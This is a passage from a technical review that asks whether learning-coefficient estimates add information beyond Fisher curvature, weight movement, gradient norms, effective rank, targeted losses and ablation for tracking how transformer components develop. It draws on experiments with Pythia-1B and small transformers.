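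The count does better on this test. After controlling for the trace, its correlation is 0.40 with a component's own ablation effect and 0.13 with the median curve. This is a success for the learning coefficient, because it shows that in the right regime the quantity it estimates contains information about a component that the usual summary of curvature does not.

This success is limited because the count is built entirely from curvatures, so it adds nothing for a researcher who already has the Fisher spectrum. The correlation also depends heavily on the threshold, and is only 0.10 at τr² = 10³. The useful setting, τr² = 10⁶, would also be hard to reach with ordinary sampling. When Ji and colleagues sampled directly over a range of lower values of τr², many chains failed their convergence checks at the higher inverse temperatures, so the count at 10⁶ comes from the spectrum alone.

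A bigger problem for anyone studying circuits is that the count's correlation with ablation was 0.09 for the 26 components inside the bracket circuit, where it was most needed, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. The mix of heads and MLPs does not explain this gap, because it appears within each type.

Ji and colleagues think a circuit component becomes more important mainly by growing steeper along directions that the data already constrain. This corresponds to moving from the first row of the three-curvature table to the second, where the trace doubles and the count stays the same. The explanation is plausible, and the trace does follow the circuit components (0.56). But this is fairly weak support, because so much of the trace's movement is common to the whole model. Following individual steep directions across checkpoints would be a better test.

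### How much lies beyond curvature

Curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate as long as the model's predictions stayed nearly intact. Ji and colleagues measured the quartic correction for 33 components at 28 checkpoints. At τr² = 10⁴, it was typically 0.032% of the estimate, and it was below 0.33% in 90% of cases. Their approximation was least reliable for MLPs, where it put the correction at no more than 2.4%.

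The quartic coefficient also seemed to carry little information about a component's role. After controlling for the trace, its correlation with the ablation effect was −0.24 for levels and −0.07 for changes. Its curve over training also had nearly the same shape in every component, with a typical rank correlation of 0.93 between any two.

Proponents could reply that the accepted region determines the result. Every smooth loss looks like a parabola up close, and part of the coefficient's appeal is that it averages over a wider neighbourhood. The measurements partly support this reply, since the quartic share of the estimate rose from 2.4% at a radius of 0.2, where typical displacements are a fifth of the weights' usual size, to 9.5% at 0.4.

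The excess over the quadratic estimate could be much larger for MLPs than for the four sampled attention heads, where it was only 2% to 11%. At a radius of 0.4, the real estimate for the layer-0 MLP was 13% below its quadratic counterpart at initialization. It rose to 18% above at step 512 and 34% above at step 2,000, around the time the circuit was forming, then fell to 3% above by the end of training.

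These MLP samples had left the region where predictions are preserved, so they describe a partly damaged model. I would not call them meaningless, since the 0.02-nat limit is a choice and a looser one might be just as defensible. But the excess then depends on how much damage the researcher allows, and we need separate evidence that it reflects something in the intact network. Temperature is the other limitation, because the quartic correction grows faster than the count as τ increases, so its share would keep rising beyond the measured range.

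Finding a single direction that is flat beyond second order may be harder still. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) studied a small grokked network containing units with dead directions. The SGLD estimate for one whole MLP block converged to 147 ± 2, but the estimate for a single dead unit was negative, and no calibration setting fixed it. The paper instead determines how fast the loss rises along such a direction directly from the geometry. If this failure of SGLD is typical, component coefficients could in principle reflect these directions, but researchers would have no practical way to use them to identify a particular one.

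### Redundant heads and interacting pairs

Ablating components one at a time misses redundancy, and the theory suggests that learning coefficients have an advantage here. For example, a network might compute a + b − ab, where a and b are the outputs of two components and both equal 1. Setting either output to 0 leaves the answer at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. Each component has a coefficient of 0 because changing it alone has no effect. Their joint coefficient is 1/2, because the error is u²v² when the two outputs change by small amounts u and v.

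At step 32,000, ablating all eight heads of layer 0 in Pythia-1B together lowered the preference for the correct closer by 2.80, while the effects of ablating each head separately added up to 0.08. By the end of training, most of this redundancy had gone, with a joint effect of 1.56 and a sum of 1.33.

The learning coefficients showed almost none of this. Ji and colleagues compared the group's joint estimate with the sum of the eight separate estimates. The joint estimate was 2.1% lower at step 32,000, which is within the sampling error, and 5.8% lower at the end of training. The gap grew while the redundancy under ablation was disappearing.

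They reasonably treat coupling between weights and redundancy under removal as different properties. But there is a simpler reason the estimate could not have behaved as in the example. It again used τr² = 10, where it amounts to the trace, and the loss u²v² has no curvature at the origin. An estimate in this regime cannot detect that kind of redundancy, although the exact joint coefficient would.

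In another experiment, Ji and colleagues did find causal information beyond curvature for pairs of components. Scaling one component's output can change how the model responds to scaling another's. They measured the part of this interaction that the two separate responses cannot account for. They then compared it with the extra effect of ablating both components, after removing the part that a model with linear responses would predict.

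On three fresh batches of strings, the median partial correlation over training was 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and about 0.05 for control pairs. The association is weak, but it appeared in every batch and remained after controlling for the pair's curvature. This shows that higher-order geometry can provide some information about a circuit. It does not support component learning coefficients themselves, because the measurement uses only scaled outputs, without weight-space volume or a sampler.

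### The gain Fisher and small ablations

The gain Fisher had by far the highest correlation with ablation, at 0.97 for changes, which leaves little for any other signal to explain. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for it, the Fisher trace had almost no association with ablation (0.02 for levels and 0.07 for changes). They report this control for the trace but not for the count.

The 0.97 correlation between the gain Fisher and the ablation effect mostly shows that a small ablation predicts a large one. The gain Fisher describes scaling a component's output by 1 + g near g = 0, and ablation sets g to −1. If the response were exactly quadratic over that whole range, the ablation effect would be half the gain Fisher, and the two would rank components identically. The effect of reducing the output by only 5% had a correlation of 1.00 with the gain Fisher. Inside the circuit, the correlation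 between the gain Fisher and full ablation is weaker, at 0.80, so complete removal there has some effect that a small reduction misses.

The gain Fisher helps explain why the trace is such a coarse measure. Scaling a head's output is the same as scaling its output weights, which is one direction in the head's 2.1-million-dimensional parameter space. The gain Fisher is the curvature in that direction, while the trace sums the curvature over all 2.1 million dimensions and gives that direction no special weight. A researcher who wants to know how much the model relies on a head can measure the curvature in that direction alone.

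These results all use ablation as the target, which favours signals that resemble ablation. A signal that does badly on this test could still carry other information about development.

### What the ordinary sampler picked up

In addition to the local measurements, Ji and colleagues ran the standard SGLD sampler on every component at every checkpoint, although they knew it moves the weights far outside the region where the model still predicts well. The resulting estimate did best when compared with the model's internal record of how far back the last unmatched opener is.

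To measure that record, they fitted a linear probe that uses the activations entering layer 2 to predict the distance. On strings with four bracket types, the probe explained 23% of the variance at initialization and 64% by step 2,000. The probe is a more independent test than ablation because it uses neither ablation nor weight geometry.

The sampler's estimate had a partial correlation of 0.46 with the probe's accuracy, and controlling for the Fisher trace as well made no difference. The correlations for the local measurements were much weaker, at −0.23 for the trace, 0.09 for the count, 0.06 for the quartic coefficient and 0.13 for the gain Fisher. In a separate comparison that removed only the trend over training, the sampler's estimate had a correlation of 0.60, while the correlations for the gradient and ablation signals were close to zero.

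At face value, the learning coefficient estimate follows the development of an internal variable when curvature and ablation do not, which is what proponents have been looking for. I think this is a promising lead but not yet evidence that the estimate adds information beyond simpler training signals.

The first difficulty is timing. Changes in the estimate and the probe between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02, so the two did not move at the same times. The result is also meant to be about how the opener-distance variable formed, but 138 of the 148 checkpoints come after step 2,000, when most of that formation was over. From then until the end of training, the variance explained went from 64% to 59%. Because a rank correlation gives every checkpoint the same weight, the result mostly reflects slow changes after the variable had formed.

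Weight size is another possible explanation. SGLD adds noise of the same absolute size to every weight, which disturbs a matrix of small weights more than one of large weights. On its own, inverse weight size, which takes almost no computation, had an adjusted correlation of 0.51 with the probe. The sampler's figure of 0.46 already controls for weight size, so weight size can't explain the whole association. On strings with two bracket types, however, the same control left only 0.24. Rerunning the sampler with noise proportional to each matrix's typical weight would show how much of the association remains.

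The probe also gives one curve for the whole model, so it cannot identify the component responsible. In a smaller experiment that came closer to doing so, Ji and colleagues ablated each of 27 early components and refitted the probe to see how much of the distance information was lost. At the final checkpoint, the amount lost had a correlation of 0.59 with the sampler's estimates and 0.45 with the ordinary ablation effect. Over 12 checkpoints, the median correlations were 0.25 and 0.28, respectively. With only 27 components, I read this as a tie.

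Proponents could answer that researchers can use the sampler without knowing which variable to look for, whereas a probe requires them to know. This would be a considerable advantage if a change in the estimate reliably indicated a new variable. In this case, the researchers already had the variable, and it would have been hard to tell from the estimate when it formed.

### Natural text and the choice of units

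These results come from a preprint about one model and one synthetic task, but they are fairly robust within that task. On a new batch of strings with new random directions, the trace's correlation with ablation for the 33-component panel was 0.55, the same as on the original batch.

The final-checkpoint correlation between the learning coefficient estimate and ablation fell from 0.64 on the synthetic strings to 0.16 on natural text with brackets, and to −0.18 among attention heads alone. The natural sample had only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 for the synthetic strings, and the researchers had not identified a circuit on natural text. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the small sample and how much from a real difference in what the two methods measure.

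The units of the weights also had a large effect. When Ji and colleagues gave every weight the same absolute displacement, instead of scaling it to the typical weight size in its matrix, the estimate's correlation with ablation rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the overall size of the displacements, so the units may not account for all of the improvement. In both sets of units, the learning coefficient estimate agreed almost perfectly with the Fisher trace, so the choice between them made far less difference than the choice of units.

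The choice of units can even reverse the direction of a developmental curve. Half the Fisher trace of the first head in layer 0 fell from 0.167 at initialization to 0.054 at the end in units fixed at the final checkpoint, but rose from 0.010 to 0.054 in units of the typical weight size at each checkpoint. They sensibly prefer fixed units, because a given displacement then means the same change in the weights throughout training. But they compared the two kinds of units over training for only seven of the 144 components, so the correlations over training might look different in the other units.

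## Weight movement, gradient size and effective rank as alternatives

The weight-change norm, the gradient norm and effective rank are all easier to compute than curvature or a sampled coefficient. If they are enough to identify when a component changes, a researcher doesn't need a sampler or any theory for that. All three can fail in known ways, and several of these failures occur together in a network with two weights.

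### A move that leaves the function unchanged

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct overall multiplier is 1. The loss, ½(ab − 1)², is zero wherever ab = 1, and all of those settings give the same function. If training moves the weights along this curve from (1, 1) to (2, ½), they end up √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, from where they started.

| Quantity | At (1, 1) | At (2, ½) |
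|---|---|---|
| Overall multiplier, ab | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient norm | 0 | 0 |
| Hessian trace, a² + b² | 2 | 4.25 |
| Exact learning coefficient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimate at τ = 1, γ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Estimate at τ = 100, γ = 1 | 0.498 | 0.499 |

The weight-change norm shows a large change, while the gradient norm shows none. The trace more than doubles, but the exact learning coefficient stays at ½ because only one direction is constrained at any point on the curve.

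The last two rows use the quadratic formula ½·τμ/(τμ + γ), where μ is the curvature across the valley, here equal to the trace. At τ = 1 the estimate still depends on how steep the valley is, so it rises even though the function is the same. At τ = 100 it hardly changes. The formula treats the valley as straight, so a real sampler would give somewhat different values. A sampled coefficient can therefore produce the same false alarm as the trace, though a milder one, unless the researcher samples at a high inverse temperature. Many of Ji and colleagues' chains failed to converge at high inverse temperatures.

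Component estimates can be more misleading. If a and b belong to different components, a has curvature b² when b is frozen, and b has curvature a² when a is frozen. At τ = γ = 1, the estimate for a falls from 0.25 to 0.10 and the estimate for b rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Setting either weight to zero still makes the output zero, so these changes do not show that the network has come to rely on b more than on a.

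Measuring each weight in multiples of its current size removes this effect, because both curvatures then equal 1 at both points. The fixed units used by Ji and colleagues would not remove it, although they keep displacements comparable across checkpoints.

### Weight movement

*Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change* (2020) measures relative weight movement in each layer by dividing the total absolute change in the weights by their total absolute size at the previous step. The aim was to see which layers were learning and when they were approaching an optimum.

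The weight-change norm rises whenever the optimiser moves the weights, even if the cause is weight decay, which has little to do with learning. On the curve ab = 1, the weights are smallest at (1, 1), so a small penalty on weight size would slowly pull a network at (2, ½) towards that point while barely changing its function. Decay is the only force on weights that the network doesn't use. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, such weights shrink to about 37% of their size in 1,000 steps, and the weight-change norm stays above zero throughout, even though the component is doing nothing.

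The learning rate multiplies every step, so weight movement makes a warm-up period look like a burst of learning and a decaying schedule look like convergence. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, so each weight's step is roughly as large as the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. The total distance a component moves then grows with the square root of its number of weights. An MLP block in Pythia-1B has 16 times as many weights as an attention head, so under Adam it would tend to move about four times as far even if both were learning equally fast.

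Weight movement between checkpoints also depends on how far apart they are. Pythia's early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and later ones come every 1,000 steps. If a component drifted at a constant speed in one direction, its measured movement would double from one early interval to the next and then level off. Dividing by the number of steps corrects this for steady drift but not for a random walk, where distance grows with the square root of time. A learning coefficient avoids this problem because it has a separate value at each checkpoint.

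The norm misses cases where the rest of the network starts to use a component whose own weights don't change, like u in the loss (au)². It can also hide small moves in steep directions. The largest curvature Wang and colleagues found in their two-layer transformer was about 5,000. At that curvature, a move of 0.02 would raise a quadratic loss by 1. But if a component has 2 million weights that each change by 0.001, it moves 1.4 in total, and the 0.02 move adds only about 0.0001 to that.

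### Gradient size

A large gradient means that the loss would change quickly if the weights moved. Gradient size is most useful as an early signal, because it can grow before the weights have moved far. Once a component's new role is stable, the gradient may return to zero, so a researcher with widely spaced checkpoints can miss the change.

The gradient's size also depends on where the weights are along a valley of equivalent settings. For the loss ½(ab − 1)², the gradient norm is |ab − 1|√(a² + b²), so the same error in ab produces a gradient 46% larger near (2, ½) than near (1, 1).

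In practice, noise is probably the larger problem. Two examples can pull a weight in opposite directions with equal force, so that each has a large gradient and their average is zero. On a random batch of B examples, the expected squared norm is

‖g‖² + s²/B,

where g is the average gradient over all the data and s² is the total variance of the gradients of single examples. Suppose ‖g‖ is 1, s² is 10,000 and B is 100. The measured norm is then about 10, nearly all of it noise. If the pressure shared by all the examples doubles, the measured norm rises by less than 2%, whereas halving the batch size raises it by 41%. Evaluating the gradient on a large fixed dataset at each checkpoint avoids most of this, at a higher cost.

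Averaging over time also matters, because gradients that don't cancel within a batch can still cancel across steps. LeDoux trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973 with the same examples in four different orders. With two fixed orders, the networks reached 99.5% test accuracy, at epochs 487 and 659. With ordinary reshuffling, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs, and another structured order suppressed learning altogether. Yet the order-dependent share of the gradient norm was about the same in all four runs. LeDoux attributes the different outcomes to whether the order-dependent contributions kept pointing the same way across steps, which a norm doesn't measure.

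The learning-rate schedule can also cause false alarms in the gradient norm. A lower learning rate lets the weights settle deeper into steep valleys of the loss instead of bouncing between the sides, so the norm may fall without any change in what the component computes.

### Effective rank

Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of a matrix's singular values. It is higher when they are more even and lower when a few dominate. Multiplying a head's output weights by ten leaves it unchanged, even though the head's output becomes ten times larger. Rotating the matrix's singular directions also leaves it unchanged, so a head could start attending to something quite different while its effective rank stayed the same.

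Effective rank can also change when the function does not. An attention head's value and output matrices act as a single product (apart from any bias terms). Suppose both are the 2 × 2 identity matrix. If training multiplies one direction by 9 in the value matrix and divides it by 9 in the output matrix, the product is still the identity, but the effective rank of each matrix falls from 2 to about 1.4. Computing the effective rank of the product avoids this spurious change.

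Weight decay can lower the effective rank of a product of two weight matrices without the model learning a new skill. Penalizing the squared size of the two matrices acts on their product like a penalty on the sum of its singular values, which in the simplest case reduces each singular value by the same amount. For example, singular values of 9 and 1 might become 8.5 and 0.5, which lowers the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.24.

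*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small language models with different batch sizes, learning rates and weight decay. It measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activations into scores for each token, and concluded that effective rank predicted performance but did not determine it. However, it compared models rather than components at successive checkpoints. The toy superposition test can't fill that gap because it used effective rank to define the event that effective rank was meant to detect.

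### The 2024 comparison of two optimisers

In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) logged an update norm, the Hessian trace and the whole-model learning coefficient while training small image classifiers. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps along the gradient, with natural gradient descent (NGD), which first multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. NGD therefore takes longer steps in flat directions, so they expected it to avoid the flattest solutions.

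The coefficient and the trace were both higher for the networks trained with NGD, and both rose during overfitting. But the coefficient levelled off over time, while the trace kept falling.

In the more relevant experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until its coefficient was stable, then copied it and continued training one copy with each optimiser. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the update norm changed little after the split, but the coefficient of the NGD copy rose steadily. A researcher watching only the update norm would have missed whatever change raised the coefficient. The trace might have shown it, but they report the trace only for separately trained networks.

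As a control, they raised SGD's learning rate a hundredfold after the split. The training and validation losses dropped sharply, so the network had improved a good deal. The update norm jumped at the same time but the coefficient stayed flat, so only the update norm reflected the improvement.

Saghir and colleagues define that norm for SGD as the gradient norm, without the learning rate, but they attribute the jump to the higher learning rate. It is unclear whether the plotted values include the learning rate or the gradient itself grew. The study also measured whole networks rather than components, and used small models, so it supports the modest conclusion that update size and the learning coefficient can each change without the other.

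### Dating phases without learning coefficients

Several recent studies divide training into phases using simpler signals. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, measured how far the direction of the weight vector had turned between pairs of checkpoints, as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Shrinking all the weights in proportion does not affect this measure, so it is immune to the simplest effect of weight decay. (The move from (1, 1) to (2, ½) would still register, at 0.14.)

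For VGG-16, an image classifier, the weight direction changed most at iteration 2,500. That date was checked by training pairs of identical networks with the same random noise and nudging one of each pair by 10⁻⁷. Nudges up to iteration 2,500 could leave the two networks in separate valleys of the loss, but later nudges did not. For ResNet-20, a second classifier, a comparison of how the networks' outputs responded to their weights gave the same date as the weight direction, but only to within about 100 to 500 iterations.

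This is good evidence that weight direction can show when a real change happened, because the nudging experiment is an independent test. However, the timing applies to the whole network and doesn't identify which layer was responsible.

For language models, effective rank dates changes less precisely, and researchers often compute it from activations instead of weights. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports the same three phases in Pythia and OLMo-2 models. The pattern held in both families when the dataset changed, and in OLMo-2 when the number of samples or the text length changed. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) places Pythia-1.4B's change from an early "drifting" phase to a later "working" phase between steps 256 and 512. Pythia has no released checkpoints between those steps, so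 the timing is known only to within a factor of two. A related measure of dimension in the same model drops sharply, recovers, and falls again late in training, so a low value alone doesn't show whether the model is early or late in training.

Research on weight matrices gives less precise timing. *Logic Before Language* (2026) tracks stable rank, which is similar to effective rank but depends more on the largest singular value, in groups of attention layers. Stable rank drops sharply early in pretraining and then gradually flattens out, with no single step marking a boundary. Models first trained on formal logic started with a lower stable rank, so the curve depends on a network's earlier training as well as on what it is currently learning.

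*Leap+Verify* (McEntire, 2026) gives the most precise dates for changes in training regime. McEntire trained GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 architectures from scratch with five random seeds each. Every 50 steps, McEntire compared the models' activations on 100 fixed sentences with those at the previous checkpoint, and used thresholds to label training as chaotic, transitional or stable. The boundary between the chaotic and transitional regimes varied by no more than 50 steps across seeds, which is also the spacing of the checkpoints.

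The learning-rate schedule could still be the cause even though the seeds agree, because they all used the same schedule. Smaller steps make consecutive activations more alike whatever the model is learning. The Qwen model left the chaotic regime at around step 1,300 of 2,000, when its cosine schedule had probably cut the learning rate to less than a third of its peak. Repeating the runs with a constant learning rate would show how much of the boundary comes from the schedule.

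The same preprint gives a reason for caution about measuring movement through the optimiser's internal state. McEntire tried to predict future weights from Adam's running averages, and the predicted losses were 100 to 10,000 times too high. The printed formula omits the learning rate of 0.00005, which would make each step 20,000 times too long and may explain much of the failure. Extrapolating from the difference between checkpoints worked far better over short horizons.

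Studies of grokking come closer to dating changes in individual components. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) tracks the similarity between attention heads. It rises from 0.93 to 0.995 near the onset of generalisation, then falls to 0.88 as the heads differentiate, while accuracy stays the same. The fall is a sign of specialisation that accuracy misses, and measuring it requires no learning coefficient. But because the score is an average over heads, it can't show which head took on which role.

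*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) treats the overall size of the weights as a cause of grokking's timing. If that is right, weight size could help predict a transition as well as identify when it happened. However, grokking in small networks may be a poor guide to language models.

Researchers can also combine these signals. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fits a hidden Markov model to several training metrics at once. The model represents training as passing through a few unobserved states, each with typical values of the metrics, and is used to infer when the run switched states. A combination like this is a harder baseline to beat than any single norm, because a false alarm in one metric may not appear in the others.

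### The missing direct comparison

A limited search found no study that compares component learning coefficients with per-layer weight-change norms or gradient norms for dating changes. Ji and colleagues controlled for the size of the weights, not how far they moved. The closest result is their finding that the sampler's estimate tracked the probe for bracket distance (partial correlation 0.46) while gradient signals did not. Most of the checkpoints came after the variable had formed, so this result provides little evidence about dating.

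Without such a test, it is unknown whether the component coefficient detects or dates changes that these signals miss. Its advantages over a noisy Hessian trace may not extend to a weight-change norm, which fails for different reasons. The phase-dating studies don't prove that simpler signals are enough, because most of them describe whole networks and some rely on activations.

The hybrid-model experiment on Pythia-1B gives some reason to expect the signals to differ. A component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change in its Fisher trace, so the norm of its weight movement would probably track that trace badly. This favours the coefficient for researchers who want to know how much the network depends on a component, and the norm for those who want to know which components' weights changed.

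The comparison would take little compute relative to estimating the coefficients. Wang and colleagues' four training runs would suit it because attention patterns independently identify the induction heads in each. Researchers could use one run to choose a rule for each signal that marks when a change starts, then apply those rules unchanged to the other three. For a fair test, they would have to correct the weight-change norm for the learning rate and checkpoint spacing, compute gradients on a large fixed dataset, and take effective rank from the product of a head's matrices. They would score each signal by the number of training steps between the start of its change and the first appearance of the head's attention pattern.

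## Loss on targeted data and ablation as alternatives

Researchers can also follow training by testing what the model does, without measuring its weights or the curvature of its loss. Loss on data that targets one skill can show when the model learns that skill, but not which component is responsible. Ablation can identify a component, though it can miss one that has a backup. Researchers can combine the two by ablating a head and measuring the loss on data for one skill. If these tests give the same answers as the learning coefficient, anyone who knows which skill to test doesn't need to run a sampler to estimate the coefficient.

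### Stages that the loss does not mark

Whole models provide the best evidence that the coefficient can change while the loss hardly does. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both quantities for two transformers. One is the two-layer language model, and the paper is the published version of the study that divided its training into five stages. The other has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each sequence has its own linear rule, which the model has to infer from several noisy input-output pairs to predict the outputs.

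The table leaves out the first stage of each run. Its fourth column gives the change in loss per doubling of the step count during each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Per doubling of steps | Change in coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | −0.43 | +22.5 |
| Language 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −0.47 | −1.57 |
| Language 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | −0.40 | +8.62 |
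| Language 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | −0.22 | +1.77 |
| Regression 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | −0.42 | +149 |
| Regression 3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −12.3 |
| Regression 4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −44.1 |
| Regression 5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | −0.05 | +3.56 |

The loss changed little in language stage 3, mainly because the stage is short. Per doubling of steps, it fell slightly faster than in the stages before and after, but one could not tell from this rate that a separate stage had begun or that the coefficient had started to fall.

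The coefficient also fell by only about 3% of what it had gained in the first two stages, and the fall isn't very robust. Hoogland and colleagues found the third stage in all five of their language runs, but some of Wang and colleagues' runs had no such stage. When Wang and colleagues measured coefficients on other datasets, the fall flattened out on several and came slightly earlier on others. They attribute these differences mostly to a change in the sampler's settings, with nβ raised from 23 to 30.

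The regression model provides stronger evidence. In its last three stages, the loss fell at a nearly constant pace, while the coefficient lost about a third of its earlier gains and then rose slightly. Repeated estimates with different random seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2, so noise can't explain the coefficient's fall of 44.1 and probably doesn't explain its fall of 12.3 either. All five regression runs went through the same stages.

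Even here, the loss marks the first two of the four boundaries, while the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian mark only one. The loss does not mark the boundary within the coefficient's fall or the one where the fall turns into a slight rise.

### What targeted losses would have shown

For the language model, targeted measures mark most of the same stages. Around the end of stage 1, the model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible prediction from the current token alone. In stage 2, its loss on common three- and four-token phrases fell sharply. In stage 3, the two heads whose output the induction heads later use began to attend more strongly to the previous token. Hoogland and colleagues measured this attention on random sequences, one head at a time, so the score shows which head changed as well as when.

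Stage 3 also shows up in a simple comparison of predictions, since it begins roughly when the two-layer model's predictions start to diverge from those of a trained one-layer model. The size of that divergence is itself a targeted loss. Wang and colleagues used such comparisons to reveal stages that ordinary loss hides. Comparing the model with a network that has no attention layers similarly reveals the bigram stage, and evaluating it on code reveals the development of induction.

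In the regression model's third stage, predictions got worse on inputs more than about three times as large as those in training, even as the loss on typical inputs kept falling. A test on large inputs would therefore have revealed the change. It is less clear whether such a test would have revealed the change in the fourth stage. Hoogland and colleagues say that performance on large inputs deteriorated in both stages, but their more detailed analysis places the deterioration between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, almost entirely in stage 3 and before the largest fall in the coefficient.

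The weights are a better clue to why the coefficient fell. Layer normalisation rescales the activations between layers, with one learned weight for each dimension. In stages 3 and 4, many of these weights in the final normalisation went to zero, and in stage 4 the same happened in earlier layers. The model's predictions came to depend on a handful of dimensions, so many other weights stopped mattering. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the coefficient.

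A targeted loss cannot detect an internal change that leaves the model's predictions the same. Suppose one layer passes a signal to another that has 64 outputs, and the signal loses a dimension that the network no longer needs. Sixty-four weights in the second layer then have no effect, and the exact coefficient falls by 32. This can happen without changing the model's output on any input. The coefficient therefore has an advantage over behavioural tests, but not over every simple signal. Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the share of normalisation weights below 0.1, which requires neither data nor sampling.

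Their main argument is that the coefficient is "unsupervised", meaning that it can detect a change before anyone understands the mechanism. They used it to find the stages first and only then looked for measures that changed at the same time. A researcher with a poor list of skills to test could have missed some of the stages. This is a good argument, but the method still depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and a tolerance for how flat the curve must be at a boundary.

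Outputs can also reveal stages of training without anyone choosing a skill to measure. In earlier work on the same two models, the group applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, to the models' outputs at successive checkpoints. Turning points in the resulting curves also divided training into stages. Some turning points can be artefacts, because a random walk produces similar curves. Even so, this method is the fairer behavioural comparison for an unsupervised coefficient.

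### Two induction heads that form at different times

The language model's two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, provide the most direct test for single components. On code, the coefficient of 1:7 peaks several thousand steps before that of 1:6, which suggests that 1:7 formed first.

Wang and colleagues checked this with the in-context learning score, which falls as a model gets better at using earlier text. They ablated either head 1:6 or head 1:7 and tracked the score over training, so that most of any remaining improvement had to come from the other head. In both cases, the score dropped at about the time the other head's coefficient peaked. They also measured a joint coefficient by letting the weights of both heads vary, and it peaked as the drop in the score without ablation ended.

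The coefficient therefore gave the correct order of events, which is better support than a match between two curves for the whole network. But the behavioural score gives the same order without a sampler. The coefficient's contribution was a reason to run the test. The ordinary in-context learning score combines the effects of both heads, so a researcher looking only at that score could easily assume that they formed together. But once attention patterns have identified two induction heads, ablating each in turn is an obvious experiment.

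Both methods also needed a well-chosen target. Wang and colleagues used code because they expected induction to matter there. Ablation scores on general text clearly show head 1:7 forming in stage 4, but they show 1:6 less clearly. A fair comparison therefore uses the coefficient measured on code and ablation measured with an induction score, and the two agree on this question.

It is hard to say whether the coefficient or the score dates the heads more accurately. Wang and colleagues match the coefficient's peak to the drop in the score for each head alone, but to the end of the drop for the pair. To show a difference of a few hundred steps, they would need to decide in advance how to date the heads from each signal.

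### Three ways to ablate a head

The choice of replacement can matter a lot. Suppose a head outputs 5 + x, where x varies between inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The next layer subtracts 5 and predicts x perfectly from the result.

- Mean ablation replaces the output with 5. The prediction becomes 0, and the average squared error is 1.
- Resampling ablation uses the head's output on an unrelated input. The prediction is then an independent draw of x, and the error is 2.
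- Zero ablation makes the prediction −5, and the error is 26.

Nearly all of the damage from zero ablation comes from losing the constant 5, which carries no information about the input.

Wang and colleagues applied all three methods to every head of the two-layer transformer throughout training. For resampling, they took each replacement from another passage in the same batch of 25. The three methods usually produced curves with similar shapes.

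| Head | Ablation effect over training |
|---|---|
| Previous-token, 0:1 and 0:4 | Rises during stage 4 |
| Current-token, 0:5 | Rises from late in stage 2, peaks in stage 4, then falls; clearest with resampling |
| Induction, 1:7 | Rises clearly in stage 4 |
| Induction, 1:6 | Differs in shape from the multigram heads, but less clearly |
| Multigram, 0:0 | Much higher than for the other layer-0 multigram heads until stage 5 |
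| Multigram, 1:3 | Peaks between stages 2 and 3, but only with zero ablation |

The peak for head 1:3 appears under zero ablation but not under the other two methods, so it may only reflect how much later computation relied on the head's average output. A researcher who used only zero ablation might take the peak as evidence of an event in that head at the boundary between stages 2 and 3.

The previous-token heads' attention to the previous token begins to strengthen in stage 3, but the damage from ablating them rises in stage 4, when the induction heads form and start using their output. Ablation therefore probably shows when the previous-token heads became useful rather than when they learned their attention pattern. An exact component coefficient could also detect this learning late, for the same reason.

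Wang and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. In their view, the coefficient distinguishes heads 1:6 and 0:5 better, while ablation generally takes less compute. But ablation also has less theory behind it, which they say is why it has so many versions. They found that resampling separated the head types most clearly, but the differences were small, so they normally used mean ablation.

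Ablation shows more clearly that head 0:0 was unusual for much of training, while the coefficient shows more clearly that it would end up as a multigram head. At step 8,500, this head spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, so ablation was right to set it apart. The coefficient partly captured this too, since its curve for 0:0 separated from those of the other multigram heads early on. Which method did better depends on whether the researcher wants the head's role at the time or its final role. Wang and colleagues judged the ablation curves by eye, as they did the Hessian traces, and did not cluster them as they did the coefficients.

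### Importance and information

At the end of training, the resampling scores rank the heads in nearly the same order as the coefficients, although in theory the two measure different things.

Suppose a component multiplies its input x by sθ, where θ is its only weight and s is a fixed number. The input has mean 0 and variance 1. The correct output is sx plus noise of variance 1, so training ends at θ = 1. With the usual log-probability loss for such noise, the loss exceeds its minimum by

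½s²(θ − 1)².

The loss is quadratic in θ for any nonzero s, so the exact coefficient is ½. Ablating the component sets its output to 0, which is also its average output, and raises the loss by s²/2. Increasing s from 0.1 to 10 therefore makes the ablation effect 10,000 times larger but leaves the coefficient unchanged.

If the component has 100 such weights, each with its own independent input, the coefficient and the ablation effect both become 100 times larger. The last column of the table gives the value a perfect sampler would return with Wang and colleagues' settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 200.

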